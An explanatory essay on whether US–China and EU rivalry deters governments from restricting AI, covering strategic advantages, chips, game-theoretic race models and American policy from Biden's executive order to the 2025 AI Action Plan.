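# Does geopolitical competition make governments unlikely to restrict AI?

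## Why do governments treat AI as a national advantage, and what would restricting it mean?

Governments decide what companies must disclose, test or refrain from doing when they build and sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They also compete with each other over who has the best systems, who owns the machines that run them, and whose products other countries adopt. Many officials and company executives argue that because of this competition, no country should ban AI or restrict it tightly, since a rival that restricted it less would take the lead. The rivals they usually have in mind are the United States and China.

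In this debate, a restriction is any government measure that limits who may build, release, sell or use AI. The term covers everything from a duty to publish a safety report to a ban on building AI, and much confusion comes from switching between the two within an argument.

### What governments expect to gain

Governments expect three kinds of advantage from AI: economic, military, and control over the standards and supply chains on which other countries depend. The Trump administration cited all three in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), writing that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" (chips, models, companies and customers) will "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". In April 2025, China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke about AI to the Politburo, the top leadership of the Communist Party. According to Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective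 Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he set out what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI". That same month the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), wrote in its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) that "the global race for leadership in AI is far from over", which implies that the EU was behind.

One advantage is economic. If AI lets workers and laboratories produce more per hour, output rises, and so do wages, profits and the taxes on both. A country whose companies sell AI to the world also earns money from exports and taxes profits that would otherwise arise abroad. In its *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) of the "AI+" initiative, China's cabinet aimed for smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, by which time the "intelligent economy" should be "a major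 growth pole". Most of these gains come from using AI, whoever invented it. The Trump administration acknowledged this on its web page for *America's AI Action Plan*, where it attributed growth, jobs and scientific progress to "the uses of technology".

Armed forces and intelligence agencies want AI to steer drones, sift surveillance data, attack and defend computer networks, and help commanders make decisions faster. In its plan for 2026 to 2030, translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, China promises to speed up work on "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and on ways to counter them. The defence publisher Janes interprets the plan as prioritising a shift towards "intelligentised" warfare. Under the American plan, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies regularly compare how far the United States and its adversaries have adopted AI for national security.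 They also gather intelligence on foreign projects in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time.

Much of this military technology begins in commercial companies. *The global AI race*, a late 2024 commentary for Brookings, a Washington think tank, makes this point in arguing against hasty AI laws. It says that American breakthroughs in aerospace, chips and computing often started in private industry, and that China deliberately moves civilian advances into its army. If that is right, a rule written for a chatbot company can also affect a defence ministry, which helps explain why security officials take an interest in what looks like consumer regulation.

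Control over standards and supply chains is a less familiar advantage. If a health ministry builds its records system on an American model that runs on American chips, it depends on American companies for prices, updates and continued access, and on the American government not to cut that access off. The American government wants more such customers, and its plan includes making sure that "our allies are building on American technology". Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed out in a comment on the plan that a government that talks of "dominance" in public makes its allies nervous about depending on it. European leaders do worry that others could turn their dependence on foreign technology against them. Xi wants China to avoid such dependence through a system of AI chips and software that the country controls by itself.

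### Why chips matter

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. Developers train it by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve the results. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that developers run many thousands of specialised chips side by side for weeks or months. The capacity to do this arithmetic is called "computing power", or often just "compute". Using a finished model also takes computing power, because every answer requires calculation. A country short of chips will therefore struggle both to train the best models and to serve them to many users.

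In April 2025, the European Commission said that the best-equipped of the EU's public AI supercomputers had up to 25,000 advanced processors. It thought the next generation of models would need sites with more than 100,000.

Chips are also physical goods, which governments can control more easily than ideas. Few companies can make the best ones, and customs officers can stop them at a border. The United States uses export controls, rules that ban the supply of goods or technology to foreign buyers or require a licence for it, to keep its most advanced AI chips out of Chinese hands. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026), Ahmed counted these controls among the pressures that could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Electricity is the other physical limit, and there China has the advantage. By the Trump administration's own account,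 American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

### The main competitors in late 2026

The United States has the strongest models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the best score among publicly available models belonged to Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. China has the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that an American model had first reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was roughly three months further behind. A country's lead is the time by which its best models are ahead of another's, and its size depends on how it is measured. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*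 reported that in May 2026 the US Commerce Department put a different Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier.

Open-weight models matter to the competition because they are cheap to adopt and a company or government can adapt one without asking its maker, advantages that test scores do not measure. The Trump administration wrote in its plan that such models could become global standards in parts of business and research, and so have "geostrategic value". By September 2026, Williams thought the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative (*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, 2026). Chinese officials also seem to have grown more confident. The researcher Meicen Sun recalled in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) that five years earlier, Chinese science officials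 still talked about not falling too far behind the United States. Many researchers found China's plan of March 2026 confident.

The EU trails both and wants capacity of its own. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build seven "gigafactories", computing centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. It offered €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract another €20 billion from investors, according to *EU's 10-billion-euro push for AI gigafactories aims to close tech gap* (Associated Press, 2026). Together the sites would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centres. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had called a European AI "essential for our future independence" in a speech quoted in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026). But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in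 a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) points out that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened, and that the sites would still depend on American chips.

### Being ahead and being better off

A country can want AI to make it better off than it would otherwise be, which is an absolute benefit, or to put it ahead of a particular rival, which is a relative advantage. If a Chinese laboratory uses AI to find a better cancer drug, American patients can take the drug too. But improvements in American drones would do little to reassure the Pentagon if Chinese drones could get past American air defences.

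Whether a rival's behaviour matters to a government depends on whether the government cares about its own total or its lead. Suppose two countries would each gain 10 units from unrestricted AI and 8 units under some safety rule. A government that cares only about its own total loses 2 units under the rule whatever the other country does. It can weigh that loss against the accidents the rule prevents, much as it would with a rule on medicines. A government that cares only about the gap between the two countries falls 2 units behind if it adopts the rule alone, but loses nothing if both adopt it, because the gap stays at zero. Only the second government is in a race and has a reason to consider what the other country will do before it legislates.

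In practice, governments care about both relative and absolute gains. Military advantage is mostly relative, and so is control of supply chains, because it makes other countries dependent. Economic gains are largely absolute, although countries do compete for export markets and for the companies. Wealth also pays for weapons, so a government that fears its rival will rarely welcome that rival getting richer. Governments mix the two kinds of gain in official texts. In the same session where he spoke of superiority, Xi also said that AI could be an "international public good".

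In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but objects that "China has the lead" conveys alarm without much information. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard argues that a lead matters only if it is a gap in a specific capability that changes what one side can do to the other, such as launching cyberattacks that the victim can neither detect nor recover from. The gap must also be large enough to defeat countermeasures and last beyond the next model release.

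This seems right, and it matters for restrictions. A rule that sets a country back two months on a benchmark does not necessarily weaken its military or trade position noticeably. It might if the delay came at the wrong moment, but showing that requires a separate argument, beyond words like "dominance" and "superiority".

### From a disclosure duty to a complete ban

Governments have a wide range of restrictions to choose from. In rough order of severity:

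1. A disclosure duty obliges developers to report on their systems, as California and New York do with laws that require safety reports from AI companies.
2. A testing or audit rule obliges someone to check a system, as New York City does by requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools.
3. Licensing makes release depend on official permission. China's system of security assessments and filings, which the State Council promised in 2025 to "optimize", comes close to this for some services.
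4. A ban on a particular use leaves the technology legal and outlaws one application, as the EU's AI Act does with certain kinds of social scoring.
5. A pause is a temporary stop to the development of more capable AI, such as the stop of at least six months that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for in an open letter in March 2023.
6. A complete ban prohibits developing AI, or AI above some level of capability, whatever its use. The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 asked for a prohibition of this second sort, to last until there was scientific agreement on safety and strong public support.

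The order is only rough, because a licence that officials grant within a week may cost a company less than a ban on the one use that brings in its revenue. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, is less strict than a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for pacing in September 2026, but said democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. A country can adopt any of these measures unilaterally, without a matching commitment from its rivals, or jointly with them.

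The claim that governments will not ban AI is therefore different from the claim that they will not regulate it, and the record is consistent with only the first. No major government had adopted a complete ban on AI development, or a pause, by December 2026. But governments do regulate AI, including those that talk most about winning. Xi told the Politburo to speed up AI laws and build early-warning systems for risks. The Trump administration attacked "onerous regulation" in its plan, but the same plan has federal agencies evaluate frontier models for national security risks and enforce export controls more strictly, and it leaves US states free to pass "prudent laws".

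Even if a complete ban on AI would hand the lead to China, it doesn't follow that requiring safety reports would. The argument is easily extended to milder measures. The Brookings commentary, for example, cites competition with China as a reason against red-teaming (hiring people to attack a model in order to find its weaknesses) and reporting duties, neither of which is a ban. Those duties may put a country at some competitive disadvantage, but the size of the disadvantage has to be worked out for each measure, and it will differ between a form to fill in and an order to stop.

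The strictness of a country's AI rules does not show how fast its AI is developing. A country with no AI rules may still move slowly because it cannot buy chips or generate enough electricity. Auditing hiring software in New York does not reduce the number of chips available for training frontier models.

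## Why would competition stop a government from restricting AI?

People who oppose restricting AI because of foreign rivals argue that if their own country stops, its rivals won't. The full argument has five premises.

1. Leading in AI gives a country a large advantage over its rivals.
2. A restriction slows the country that adopts it.
3. Rivals would not adopt a matching restriction.
4. Rivals that promised to adopt one could cheat without anyone finding out.
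5. Governments believe all this and act on it.

The premises, if true, support the prediction that governments will not restrict AI. Many people who use the argument also want to conclude that governments *should* not restrict AI, but that doesn't follow, because the harm from pursuing a lead might outweigh the benefits. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, identifies and rejects three assumptions that a supporter of deregulation has to make: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules cause delays long enough to matter, and that the security gained by being first exceeds the new dangers created by rushing.

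The argument holds if either premise 3 or premise 4 is true, that is, if rivals would refuse a joint restriction or would accept one and break it in secret. To rebut it by attacking these premises, a critic must show both that rivals might agree to a restriction and that others could catch them cheating.

How much each premise matters depends on the measure.

| Premise | Complete ban on frontier AI | Disclosure or testing duty |
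|---|---|---|
| 1. Large advantage | Essential | Essential, and a short delay must be enough to lose it |
| 2. Slows the country | True almost by definition | The doubtful step |
| 3. Rivals would not follow | Essential, unless premise 4 holds | Irrelevant if the duty causes little delay |
| 4. Undetected cheating | Essential, unless premise 3 holds | Irrelevant if the duty causes little delay |
| 5. Governments act on this | Essential | Essential, even where voters want the rule |

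People disagree about a complete ban because they expect different responses from rival countries, but the dispute over requiring companies to publish safety reports is about how much of a burden the reports would be. If the reports don't noticeably delay a company's next model, a rival country gains nothing by not requiring them, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could catch it cheating.

### A game for two countries

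Game theorists study such situations by writing down what each player gets under every combination of choices. Suppose two countries each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to restrict AI or to race. A country gains *a* if it is ahead and loses *a* if it is behind. If either country races, both also suffer a harm *h*, such as an accident or the loss of human control over an AI system. The results for one country are as follows.

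| | Rival restricts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country restricts** | 0 | −a − h |
| **Country races** | a − h | −h |

If both race, neither gets ahead, so each bears only the harm.

Say that *a* is 5 and *h* is 2. If the rival restricts, racing brings 5 − 2 = 3, while restricting brings 0. If the rival races, racing brings −2, while restricting brings −7. Racing is better in both cases, so both countries race and end at −2, although both would have had 0 if both had restricted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither defected. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the popular claim that the AI race has no pause button as having this structure, and then disputes it.

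If *h* rises to 8 and *a* stays at 5, each country does best by matching its rival. If the rival restricts, racing yields 5 − 8 = −3, which is worse than the 0 from restricting. If the rival races, racing yields −8, which is better than the −13 from restricting. Mutual restriction and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

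When *h* is less than *a*, a government races even if it is certain that its rival will not, so an agreement needs penalties to hold. When *h* is greater than *a*, a government races only if it fears that its rival will, so an agreement has to reassure each government that the other will not race.

How much reassurance is enough? Suppose the rival has promised to restrict but secretly races with probability *p*.

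- Restricting brings 0 if the rival keeps its promise and −a − h if it does not, so on average it brings −p(a + h).
- Racing brings a − h if the rival keeps its promise and −h if it does not, so on average it brings (1 − p)a − h.
- Restricting is better when −p(a + h) > (1 − p)a − h. The term −pa appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves −ph > a − h, or **p < 1 − a/h**.

With *a* = 5 and *h* = 8, the limit is 1 − 5/8, or 37.5%. A government that puts the chance of cheating at 30% should restrict, and one that puts it at 40% should race, even if the two agree about the dangers of AI. The limit rises with *h*. It is 9% when *h* is 5.5 and 90% when *h* is 50. If *h* is below *a*, the limit is negative, so a government should race even if it is certain there will be no cheating.

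### What the game leaves out

In the model, the two countries choose simultaneously and only once. This matters a lot in the version with the larger harm. If one country could restrict first, publicly and in a way it could not quickly reverse, its rival would get 0 for restricting and −3 for racing, so it would restrict too. Restricting first is then safe, provided the rival also thinks *h* exceeds *a*. In the prisoner's dilemma, restricting first is a mistake because the rival would race and get 3, leaving the first country with −7.

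The game also assumes that one racer causes as much harm as two. If a rival is certain to race, restricting then prevents no harm and only puts the government behind, so the government never gains by it. But a second racer might increase the harm, for example by forcing the first to skip tests. Suppose one racer causes a harm of 8, two cause 14, and falling behind is a loss of 5. Racing then gives the government −14, while restricting gives it −5 − 8 = −13, which is slightly better.

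In the game, both countries are equally strong, want the same things and agree on the size of *a* and *h*. Each also acts like a single person, although in reality ministries, companies, courts and voters all shape a country's decisions.

The game treats all harm as shared, and its most serious omission for the lighter measures is harm that a country can prevent on its own. Suppose a rule on fraud or hiring software lowers a country's relative position by 0.1 and prevents a harm of 1 to its own citizens. The country gains 0.9 by adopting the rule, whether or not its rival does the same. Much AI regulation is of this sort. The logic of the race applies fully only to measures that greatly weaken a country's position to prevent harms that a rival could cause anyway.

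### Published models of rival governments

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American research organisation RAND, published a very similar game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose the same amount, c. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x.

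In this model, a country's gain from accelerating alone is (0.5 − x)(A − B), the improvement in its odds multiplied by the difference between first and second place. If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in a coordination game of the stag hunt type.

The formula implies that a government can believe first place is enormously valuable and still have little reason to cut safety, if cutting it would barely change who comes first. Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 4, and accelerating alone improves a country's odds of winning from 50% to 70%. The temptation to accelerate is then 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, a fifth of the difference between winning and losing. Mutual caution is stable if the shared harm from accelerating exceeds 1.2.

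Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose in repeated rounds until one reaches AGI, with both collecting smaller returns from ordinary AI along the way. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. If AGI is likely to be many rounds away, caution can last, provided the countries earn more per round when both are cautious than when both accelerate. That condition may well fail, since faster development also brings better products before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the same risks and benefits, and that first place is better than second, though a country that can cheaply copy the winner might prefer to come second.

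Whether a model produces a prisoner's dilemma depends almost entirely on how its designers value the shared harm. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any country that pauses alone loses security, so all of them reduce their safety work to the minimum. But the formula has no term for the shared harm. This makes it the game above with *h* set to zero, and the prisoner's dilemma follows from that assumption.

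Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach the opposite conclusion about artificial superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all fields. People who argue for an American race to build it usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those same assumptions, a race could provoke a war between great powers, lead to a loss of control over the AI and undermine liberal democracy. A state that puts survival first would then prefer mutual restraint to a race, and the obstacle would be a lack of trust. Both sides of this debate can get the game theory right and still reach different conclusions because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

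*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tries to calculate how dangerous an AI race would have to be for states to pause. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe, C, relative to the value of winning safely, which is set at 1.

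For a winner-takes-all contest between equals, the paper's formulas and values give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, mutual racing is the only stable outcome. Above about 8.9, each state does best to pause even if the other races. In between, both mutual racing and mutual pausing are stable, as in a stag hunt. The thresholds fall if the states are less sure what it takes to build superintelligence. Doubling the paper's measure of this uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

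When one state is ahead, the two states should pause at different values of C. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike, the same formulas imply that it should pause whatever its rival does once C exceeds about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The state behind should join a pause only once C exceeds about 3.6. Between those values the leader pauses and the other races, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Opponents of an American pause fear a similar outcome, but here the leader pauses knowingly and in its own interest.

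However, the model has a weakness that affects its main conclusion, because a state that "pauses" can still win. Its chance is about 18% against a racing rival of equal strength, so pausing in the model is closer to developing AI with maximum care than to stopping. The results are therefore better evidence about strict safety rules than about a complete ban, under which a country would give up the contest.

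*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) analyzes a series of games. In the last one, risks such as misuse and proliferation accumulate, which could also create conditions for cooperation.

### Trading safety for speed

Governments and companies usually decide how many precautions to take, rather than whether to stop or race. Much of the later work on that choice builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

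A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. But the cut also adds risk in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, they keep full safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

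When μ, the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting, is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. With two teams, halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero. When μ is much higher, no team has a reason to cut corners.

Less intuitively, knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. For two teams with maximum enmity and μ at 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, about 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both know each other's as well. Teams that discover they are nearly level have the most to gain from cutting safety. At low enmity, sharing this information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, but neither is ever safer than both teams knowing nothing.

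*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) applies similar reasoning to states that learn over time. In each period, a state can deploy a technology now or wait until it understands it better, and it can choose a powerful version or a weaker, safer one. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is very weak, the lagging state holds back until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. But if hostility is high and the lagging state is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety to gamble on winning, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. In the model, a hostile rival is most tempted to gamble when it is slightly behind, which is a problem for a policy of keeping it there.

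They also found that safer technology can increase the total risk. A government that holds back its most powerful system because it might fail will be more willing to deploy it once engineers have made failure somewhat less likely. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the total risk.

If the danger comes from a lagging rival's desperation, the leader might persuade it to hold back by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. This deal can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow.

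### When a rule helps and when it backfires

All of these models assume that caution is good for the group. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when that is true. They simulated a population of developers who meet in races, earn payoffs, and copy whoever does well. Safe developers give up some of their payoff and move at speed 1. Unsafe ones move at a higher speed *s*, but may suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained. Some developers start out safe, then copy what their opponent did in the previous round.

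In a short race, where the final prize is worth far more than anything earned on the way, developers who are all unsafe reach the prize *s* times as fast but lose it if a setback occurs. The group therefore does better with safety when the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe conduct spreads unless the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

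For unsafe developers who move one and a half times as fast, these limits are about 33% and 78%. The consequences for regulation differ sharply:

- If the risk is above 78%, developers choose safety by themselves, and a rule changes little.
- If it is between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off with safety but nobody chooses it. A rule helps.
- If it is below 33%, speed is better for the group as well, and a rule that enforces safety makes the group poorer.

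In a long race, where each round's earnings matter more than a distant prize, safe developers can often compete with unsafe ones. Unsafe conduct becomes rare in such a race once either setbacks or detection are likely enough.

Han and colleagues find that regulation can backfire, but they average only the racers' payoffs. The results hold in some versions where all the racers share the setbacks, but none of these calculations include people outside the race. Two companies may benefit from taking a 30% chance of disaster even if that risk is terrible for the public. If outsiders bear much of the harm, a rule helps even when the chance of disaster is well below 33%.

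### Races that unfold over time

Real competitors watch each other and react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows the further ahead it gets. When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, and when it is high, only pacing is stable.

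In the worked game, mutual racing stayed stable however large the harm was. These companies, by contrast, can respond to each other. If one stops, the other soon leads alone. The danger then depends on the leader's own progress, which gives it a selfish reason to slow down too. The analysis is about companies, but its authors think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

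They also examined secrecy. If a company can hide a new capability for some time before deploying it, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking ranks more attractive and pacing harder to sustain. Knowing what a rival is doing is therefore useful when a company can respond to a breach before it is too late. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information rests on a different assumption. In the 2013 model, each team picks its safety level once and can't respond to the others' choices, so a team that knows a rival is close may cut safety to stay ahead.

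In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asked how long a government would have to respond. Gan modelled a leader and a follower six months behind, using illustrative numbers that come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, it also stops producing ideas to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to close the gap. A country that paused alone would therefore lose its lead more slowly, at first, than the six-month gap suggests. However, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

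The same model partly supports the case against acting alone. If the follower keeps racing, some domestic rules, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, make the leader's own development safer but raise the danger for the world as a whole. They slow the leader late in development, when AI is already very capable, so the follower can catch up at the most dangerous stage.

In Gan's model, a joint pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. But chips accumulate during the pause, so a cheater could advance increasingly fast, leaving the other country less time to react. In the main example, the pause stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. Adding joint, verified safety research extends it to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is sustainable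 even at the start. The exact months mean little, given where the inputs come from, but the mechanism is more persuasive. It suggests that a pause gets harder to maintain if chip production continues.

A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), applies a similar model to three companies. When the companies race in the model, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates its own engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that limits the share of computing power each company uses to make models more capable, they take 69 months. If only one company adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk.

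Governments are in a harder position than companies because a legislature can impose a common rule on every laboratory in its territory, but nobody can impose one on both the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a state, but has much more difficulty beyond its borders.

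### The race to the bottom and the Brussels effect

The models so far are about who gets AI first. Governments also compete over where companies build, invest and pay tax. In regulatory competition, governments adjust their rules in response to each other's rules, to attract or protect industry. This becomes a race to the bottom if each government loosens its rules because others have done so, or might.

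Competition can stop a government from restricting AI only under three conditions. Companies must be able to move, or at least make governments believe that they would. Governments must want those companies enough to give up some protection for their citizens. And the rule must apply where the work happens, so that a company can escape it by leaving. Porter's 1999 article on trade and pollution, cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), contrasts a "race to the bottom" with being "stuck at the bottom". The second phrase may suit a new technology better, because where a government has few rules to repeal, competitive pressure would mainly keep new laws from passing.

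Strict rules can also spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules become standards elsewhere without a treaty. Apple, for example, switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after an EU mandate. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a global company that faces many sets of rules complies with the strictest, then lobbies other governments to adopt the same ones, because it has already paid to comply and competitors that haven't would then have to.

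A government with a large market can regulate the sale of AI products with less fear of competition than it can regulate AI development. A company can avoid a French limit on training AI models by training them in Texas, but a rule on models sold in France applies wherever they were trained. The sales rule also binds foreign rivals, so it does not put domestic companies at a disadvantage in that market. A complete ban on development is about the hardest restriction to spread to other countries through market pressure, because a country that bans training at home gives foreign laboratories no commercial reason to stop.

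Even for products, the Brussels effect works only if companies would rather comply than leave the market. This choice is central to *AI regulation*, a 2025 article by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold that treats companies as players alongside governments. In its domestic game, a government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. The government then steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and companies may finally withdraw. The game can end without regulation, with compliance, with partial evasion or with companies leaving the market.

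When many countries regulate AI, four outcomes are possible. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, or they may agree on common rules. One large market may impose its standard on the rest, which is known as the Brussels effect. Or each country may insist on its own rules so firmly that companies have to build separate products, as China's controls on data and foreign AI systems already encourage. Companies can exploit even small differences between countries' rules, but if the rules differ a lot, everyone loses the savings of a global market.

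Lancieri and colleagues expected fragmentation, with some cooperation among like-minded countries, and thought a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term. They pointed out that Meta and Apple had delayed or withheld AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty, and that the US government was promoting looser rules. They based this forecast more on their reading of events in early 2025 than on their game, which allows all four worlds.

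Companies have a more lasting effect through regulatory capture, in which rules come to reflect what companies want instead of the public interest. In the two-country games, a government leaves AI unrestricted because it fears another government. When companies are also players, it may do so because they persuaded it to by citing the rivalry. Capture could produce the same weak rules in a country with no foreign competitor.

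### What models can show about real governments

The models show that rivalry does not necessarily make restricting AI irrational. In most of them, two selfish governments that each want to be ahead can still prefer mutual restraint if they think the shared harm is large compared with what they would gain by abandoning restraint. The models also show that an official judging whether a pause is feasible learns more by asking how much cutting safety would improve the country's chances of coming first than by asking how valuable coming first would be.

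Nobody has measured the value of a lead in AI or the probability of a catastrophe, so modellers take these figures from surveys or scenarios, or choose them for convenience. Han and colleagues built a model because data on the race were hard to obtain. The worked game is a dilemma when *h* is 2 but a question of trust when *h* is 8, and informed people disagree about AI risk by much more than this difference.

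Governments also do not decide the way players in a game do. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a ruling party is also playing a domestic game, in which the next election may matter more than the country's long-term interest. A government also acts on its own estimate of the danger, which may differ from its rival's, and the two may not know each other's estimates.

It is hard to infer a government's motives from its decision not to restrict AI, because several explanations fit that decision equally well. The government may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where it does better without restrictions whatever its rival does. It may be willing to restrict AI if its rival does too, but not trust the rival to do so. It may think the danger is small, in which case it would not restrict AI even without a rival. Or companies may have persuaded it not to. The corresponding remedies are penalties for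 cheating, better monitoring, evidence about risk, and limits on lobbying.

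## How has rivalry with China shaped American AI rules?

American officials have talked about China at almost every step when deciding which AI rules to repeal, block or write. Their statements don't prove their motives, but anyone can check what they decided, whether they gave China as a reason, and how often giving that reason got them the law they wanted.

### From Biden's order to "Winning the Race"

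President Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI in October 2023. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations, more than any known model had then used, to inform the Commerce Department and share the results of its safety tests. Biden imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents certain powers over industry. Most of his other instructions were to federal agencies. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists American leadership in AI among the order's aims.

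Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their platform the previous July, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Three days after the repeal, Trump signed an order making it federal policy to sustain America's "global AI dominance". The new order did not name China, though dominance implies competition with other countries. The repeal ended the reporting duty immediately, and Congress did not replace it.

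The change of president explains the repeal better than anything China did. The repeal was not a reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model only alarmed Washington the following week. Biden had also faced competition from China and wanted to keep the American lead, but he thought a reporting requirement was compatible with doing so.

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He warned other governments against cheap, subsidised technology from "authoritarian regimes", an obvious reference to China. But his complaints about regulation were mostly about Europe, where American companies must follow EU rules on privacy and online content. The speech changed no law, but the United States and the United Kingdom then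 declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China did sign.

In July 2025, the administration put the rivalry in the title of its plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. In its opening pages, Trump called it a "national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. According to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, the administration meant to remove regulations, review past actions of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and consider each state's "AI climate" when awarding federal money. The plan instructed federal agencies and left state laws in force, but states now had reason to worry about their funding if the administration thought they regulated AI too heavily.

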